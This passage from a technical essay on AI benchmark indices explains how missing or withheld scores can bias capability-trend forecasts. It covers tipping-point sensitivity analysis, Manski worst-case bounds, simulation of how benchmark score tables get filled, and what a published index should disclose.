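| 0.8 logits lower | 5% | 1.20 | 2.5 |
| 2 logits lower | 1.5% | 1.50 | 2.0 |

A tipping point is the smallest shift that changes the conclusion. If a decision depends on whether the threshold is at least 2.5 years away, the tipping point is δ = 0.8. Few readers can judge a shift in logits, so a report could add an example in percentages: "The forecast falls to 2.5 years if old models' missing scores are 0.8 logits lower than predicted, for example 5% instead of 10%."

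The same table should include sampling error. If the rate has a standard error of 0.1, its 95% interval at δ = 0 is about 0.8 to 1.2, so the wait could be from 2.5 to 3.8 years. At δ = 0.8, the range is 2.1 to 3.0 years. A tipping point based on the central estimate alone would make the conclusion look more robust than it is.

#### What the shift does to the slopes

The example holds every slope at 1. If the slopes can vary, the fit can account for old models' low scores by making the new benchmarks steeper. With δ = 0.5, new models lead by 2 logits on the old benchmarks and by 2.5 on the new ones, so scores on the new benchmarks rise by 1.25 logits a year. A target 3 logits away is then 2.4 years off on a new benchmark but still 3 years off on an old one. The forecast should therefore specify the benchmark and score that define its threshold.

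Real tables also have gaps on the other side, where nobody has run new models on abandoned benchmarks. Suppose a third of the benchmarks have scores from both groups, a third only from old models and a third only from new ones. If the old models' missing scores are lower than predicted by δ_old, and the new models' by δ_new, the lead is

```
2 + (δ_old − δ_new)/3
```

An analyst who applies a single δ to every empty cell could find no effect on the trend, because equal shifts in the two groups cancel. A shift in either group alone would still change the trend, so the two shifts need to vary separately, for example on a grid with one shift along each axis.

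#### Is the shift plausible?

The best evidence about δ comes from running the random sample of missing cells recommended earlier. Suppose 25 such runs score 0.1 logits below prediction on average, with a standard error of 0.16. The 95% interval for δ would be about −0.2 to 0.4, so δ looks unlikely to reach a tipping point of 0.8 for models that evaluators can still test.

For withdrawn models, the analyst can use the errors from the dense table to set the range for δ. If predictions in the erased corner were 0.3 logits too high on average, a sensible range would centre on 0.3 rather than zero. Errors on single cells are a poor guide to this range because they are much larger than any likely average shift. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, which is about 0.7 logits when the prediction is 10% and the true score is lower. But if 50 cells miss by about 0.8 logits independently of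 one another, the average miss has a standard error of only 0.11, so a shift of 0.8 across all of them would need a common cause.

A wrong slope could be that cause. On a benchmark with a true slope of 1.4, new models would lead by 2.8 logits instead of 2, which gives δ = 0.8. Slopes vary a great deal, so an error of this size would not be surprising on one benchmark. To affect the whole trend, the new benchmarks would have to be, on average, about 40% steeper than assumed. That could happen if developers had started training for the kinds of tasks in the new benchmarks.

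Withholding low scores could also cause the shift δ, and the earlier formula δ = γ₄ · s² shows how strong the withholding would have to be. If comparable models' scores vary by 0.4 logits, a shift of 0.8 logits requires the odds of publication to be ten times as high for a score of 15% as for one of 10%. If the scores vary by a full logit, the odds need to be only about 1.4 times as high. A reader who knows how a particular developer reports its results can judge these ratios much more easily than δ itself.

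### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski proposed an approach that makes no assumption about the missing values. The analyst sets every missing score to its lowest possible value, then to its highest, and reports the range of results. For an average score, the width of that range is simply

```
width = share of cells missing × 100 points
```

If 4% of cells are missing, as in the table from *Coresets Before Score Sets*, the bounds are only 4 points apart, which is close enough to answer most questions. In a matrix with only 7% of its cells filled, they are 93 points apart.

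The bounds can also be too wide to establish a trend. In the example with the threshold, suppose the new models score 50% on everything. The old ones then score 12% on the half of the benchmarks they took. If their missing scores can be anything from 0% to 100%, their overall average is between 6% and 56%. The change over the two years is then between a gain of 44 points and a loss of 6 points, so the bounds don't show whether the models improved.

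The rate has no finite bounds on the logit scale, because the logits of 0% and 100% are infinite. Clipping scores at 0.1% and 99.9% bounds it between −1.2 and 2.2 units a year, and clipping at 0.01% and 99.99% bounds it between −1.8 and 2.8. The width of this range depends on where the software clips the scores, so the range is not a useful summary of the evidence.

Weak assumptions can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose the old models wouldn't beat the new ones on the missing benchmarks, but would get at least one question in 200 right. Their missing scores are then between 0.5% and 50%, the rate is between 0.5 and 1.8 units a year, and the wait is between 1.6 and 6 years. These ranges are still wide, but a critic can accept or reject each assumption. If δ-adjustment produces a narrower range, the extra apparent precision comes from the choice of δ.

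### Simulating the whole process

Simulation takes the most work, because the analyst has to describe how testers and developers behave. In return, the true trend is known. A suitable simulation would:

1. Draw models, both flagships and small ones, whose abilities rise at a chosen rate, and benchmarks whose difficulties rise with them.
2. Generate scores with realistic noise.
3. Decide which cells to fill using the dates, the models' abilities and, in some versions, the scores themselves.
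4. Adjust step 3 until the simulated table matches the real one in its fill rate, its number of scores per model and its overlap between old and new benchmarks.
5. Fit the index as usual and record the trend, its interval and any acceleration.

Suppose the true trend is 0.55 units a year and 200 simulated tables give estimates that average 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fit then underestimates the trend by about 13%. Chance can't explain the difference, because the average of 200 estimates has a standard error of only 0.004. If 150 of the 200 nominal 95% intervals contain 0.55, their actual coverage is 75%. Running the same simulation with steady progress would show how often the missing scores alone produce an apparent acceleration. Ho and colleagues' simulation could not show this because its benchmarks were chosen at random.

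*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* does make some missing scores depend on ability. In its simulated test of security products, for example, a weak product faces only easy attacks, while the strongest faces mostly hard ones. An item response model recovered the true rankings almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.993 across 150 combinations of sparsity and difficulty range.

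That result supports item response models for ranking but not for measuring trends, because a rank correlation stays at 1 even if the fit halves every distance between models. The simulated tables were also at least 30% full, and each cell in the four main examples used 200 to 1,000 trials, so the data could easily outweigh the penalty. The simulated scores came from the same curve that the model fitted. The paper warns that scores missing not at random may bias the estimates.

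A more demanding simulation would generate scores that break the index's assumption of one ability per model. Models could have a separate coding ability that starts to rise faster in 2024, the same year that testers move towards coding benchmarks. Fitting the index to these scores might then show a general acceleration. If it often does, the analyst has a specific alternative explanation to test against the real scores.

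### What a published index should report

Most of these checks are impossible for outsiders unless the index builder publishes more than a chart. *Frontier Lag* sets a useful example, although it didn't build the index it used. It deposited a frozen copy of Epoch AI's scores from April 2026 with the benchmark-level results, so that others can build alternative indices, and published a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to the file. A published index should come with:

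- A dated copy of the score matrix with the source, test settings and date of every score, and the reason for each empty cell where the builder knows it.
- The scores before and after processing. Epoch AI, for example, corrects for an error rate of 43% in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, which turns a raw score of 28.5% into 50%.
- A rule for benchmark revisions. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* treats a benchmark as new if more than half of the models change score between two captures and the median change is at least one point.
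- The inclusion rules, the scores they removed, and the priors, penalties and anchors. Epoch AI notes that it may revisit its two anchor models, so each release should state which ones it used.
- The number of scores and the uncertainty for every model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* gives medians of 17 benchmark items and a posterior standard deviation of 0.12, but a reader who wants to check a trend needs the figures for the oldest and newest models.
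- The number of models that each pair of benchmarks shares, counting only scores between 10% and 90%.
- Joint posterior draws or repeated refits, so that others can calculate the uncertainty in the gap between any two models.
- The trend with each era's benchmarks removed, and the error in the trend when cells are erased from a dense table.
- A tipping point for each main conclusion, in percentage points as well as logits, with the evidence for thinking that the real shift is smaller.
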